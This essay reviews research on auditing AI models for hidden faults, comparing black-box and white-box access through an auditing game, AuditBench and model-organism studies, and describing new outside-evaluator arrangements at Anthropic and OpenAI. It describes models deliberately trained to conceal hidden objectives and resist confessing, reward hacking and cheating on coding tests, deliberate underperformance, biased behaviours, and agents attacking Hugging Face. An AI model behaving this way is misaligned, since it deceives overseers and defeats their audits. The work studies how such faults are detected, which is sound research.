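In concept injection, the experimenter knows which concept was injected, whereas an auditor looking for dangerous behaviour usually doesn't know what to look for and may not know whether there is any.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors of this kind need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. Publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had so far relied on queries, outputs and limited documentation. Some developers wanted to keep these limits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

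Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why outputs fall short:

- Nobody can test all possible inputs, so auditors choose the ones that seem relevant and can miss rare failures, such as a backdoor that only a particular phrase triggers.
- Auditors can't study parts of a system separately, for instance to tell whether the model or a filter blocked an answer.
- A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.
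- Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" proposes giving auditors white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own evaluations. To protect trade secrets, an auditor could have "de facto" white-box access, running any process on the model without being able to copy its weights. NDIF offers researchers similar access to open models.

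Their list of what each level of access permits is hard to dispute, since a chat interface doesn't let anyone compute gradients. But the list doesn't show how much more an auditor would find with more access. Measuring that requires auditors with different levels of access to look for the same thing.

### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the training process without doing what its designers wanted. Four teams with different access to the model, who didn't know the objective, then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

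The tally alone can't show whether access to activations or to training data made the difference. A team with both could find the objective by searching the data for suspicious passages, without reading any activations. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need some teams with the weights but no data, and others with the data but only chat access to the model.

They would also need several teams of each kind. If just one of the four teams had less access and just one team failed, they would be the same team a quarter of the time even if access made no difference. The game is hard to extend because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

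### Fifty-six models and thirteen toolkits

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They gave each of their versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they trained four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of discouraging confessions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each toolkit. After each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

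| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Requires activations | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5 |
| Prefills, sampled user messages or raw text completion | No | 34.5–35.0 |
| Prefills, with a second model writing varied inputs | No | 51.6 |
| Sampled user messages, with the same help | No | 53.2 |
| Raw text completion, with the same help | No | 58.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

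The other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe activations in words), also fell short of the best black-box ones. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

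Extra information can make an investigating agent worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those. In another case, an autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests in a model that cheats on coding tests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

These results compare particular tools. They don't show that an auditor is better off without the weights, because an auditor who has the weights can use every black-box tool too, whereas the agent got only one extra tool at a time. The white-box tools also didn't include some of the methods that Casper and colleagues consider most valuable, such as gradient-based attacks and further training.

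In this benchmark, "black-box" access also includes more than most outsiders have. The three best tools let the agent write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format altogether. The relevant figure for someone with only an ordinary chat interface is 35.5 per cent.

The tools that require no activations may owe some of their success to training data. Raw text completion with help found the behaviour in 82.6 to 86.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned it from documents. Those models had trained on 40,000 texts describing the behaviour, and may produce similar passages when they continue text. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When user messages were sampled from it, some of the users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while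 none of the white-box tools helped. The agent could therefore learn something about the training data from the model's outputs, without access to the data or the activations.

### The training behind a test model

Any benchmark of this kind relies on models that researchers have deliberately given a fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the method used to introduce the fault can affect which tools work. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An agent then investigated 163 of these models, with or without white-box tools.

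All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21. Without white-box tools, the agent scored higher when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

The researchers also retrained 80 models from an earlier benchmark so that they kept more of their general ability. The logit lens, which reads activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the last layer, tended to be more helpful for finding a model's hidden rule when the model had regained more ability. AuditBench found little use for this tool, and damage from training might be part of the reason. The evidence is only correlational, and the relationship varied among the medical models. A related tool revealed more about race-bias models with better medical accuracy but less about gender-bias models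 with better chat quality.

### Do descriptions of activations add anything?

Some white-box tools use a second model to turn activations into sentences. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these sentences contain anything the second model couldn't have worked out from the original text.

In one task used by Li and colleagues, the first model reads a text that mentions the United States. The second model receives the first model's activations and has to name the country's currency. If it answers "dollar", it may have decoded that fact from the activations, or it may have decoded only "United States" and supplied the currency itself. Li and colleagues therefore added a control in which the second model gets the text but no activations.

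The experiments tested two methods on six kinds of fact. LIT trains a second model to interpret activations and passes it those from all positions. Patchscopes passes the second model one activation at a time and usually needs no training.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method beat the control. Li and colleagues then taught the first model facts about invented people with invented attributes, which the second model couldn't know. The first model learned the facts, but both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

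They also reversed the test, so that only the second model knew the invented people. An accurate description of the first model's activations could not have contained these facts, yet LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45 and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of the correct answers could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. Still, the second model was apparently answering from its own knowledge. The study used only 8-billion-parameter models and tested mostly question answering, so larger models might do better.

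In concept injection, the injected word isn't in the text, which is a control that the currency task lacks. An auditing benchmark can have this control too. In AuditBench, one model's hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, and the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 with activation oracles. The oracles worked on activations from generic prompts, so restating those prompts would hardly have pointed to regulation. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two assisted black-box tools, so the information was available without the activations.

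### Finding a behaviour and explaining it

In AuditBench, an agent gets credit for naming a behaviour, even without knowing what produces it. Outputs are often enough for this, because a hidden behaviour has to show up in some output to matter to a user. In practice they aren't always enough, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025 in which black-box access was insufficient to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

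Outputs can also show that a detail in the prompt affects the answer. If a model gives Asian patients low doses, an auditor could establish that race affects the dose by changing only the race stated in the prompt.

Race might affect the dose because the model infers a lower body weight and calculates the dose from that, or because a shortcut from its training links the word directly to the answer. The auditor could state the patient's weight in every case and see whether the difference disappears. If it did, that would support the first explanation, but the stated weight might instead have suppressed the shortcut. To test the first explanation directly, a researcher would locate the model's representation of weight, hold it fixed while changing the patient's race, and see whether the dose still changed.

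Few of the white-box tools in these benchmarks change activations to test a proposed mechanism. Autoencoders, oracles and the logit lens only read activations, and the agent used them to get ideas that it then tested with prompts. Honesty steering changes activations, but only to alter the model's general manner. The benchmarks therefore show that current white-box tools often help little in finding a behaviour, but they don't test whether patching or ablation can explain one.

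### Who can check a claim about a closed model?

The replications on open models make Lindsey's result more believable, but they can't confirm the 20 per cent figure for Opus 4.1. To confirm it, an outsider would have to run the same experiment on Opus 4.1 with their own concept words, controls and grading, and Anthropic would have to give them access to the model's internals.

Developers began to admit outsiders in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

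| Developer | Outside assessor | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six staff; no access to model architecture or customer data |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or controls | Six people for four months |
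| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will publish findings |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

The details of METR's access at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Keeping the architecture off limits could restrict causal experiments, because researchers have to specify a layer and a component to patch an activation. Anthropic could get round this with a tool that runs the patch without revealing the architecture.

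ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors at OpenAI may receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the project. In principle, this combines what Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access. Goodfire's project looks closest to the experiments on open models, because the company builds interpretability tools and made the autoencoders that AuditBench used.

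Access during training also affects when an audit can take place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This argument for earlier access would apply even to an assessor who used only prompts.

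Critics say OpenAI has not given assessors the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

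The companies still choose who examines them, and other researchers can't rerun the work an assessor does inside a company, so readers have to judge the findings partly by the conditions under which the assessors worked. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo describe those conditions and their limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Casper and colleagues asked for this kind of disclosure in 2024, because finding no problems is weaker evidence when an auditor could only send prompts than when the auditor could also change the activations.
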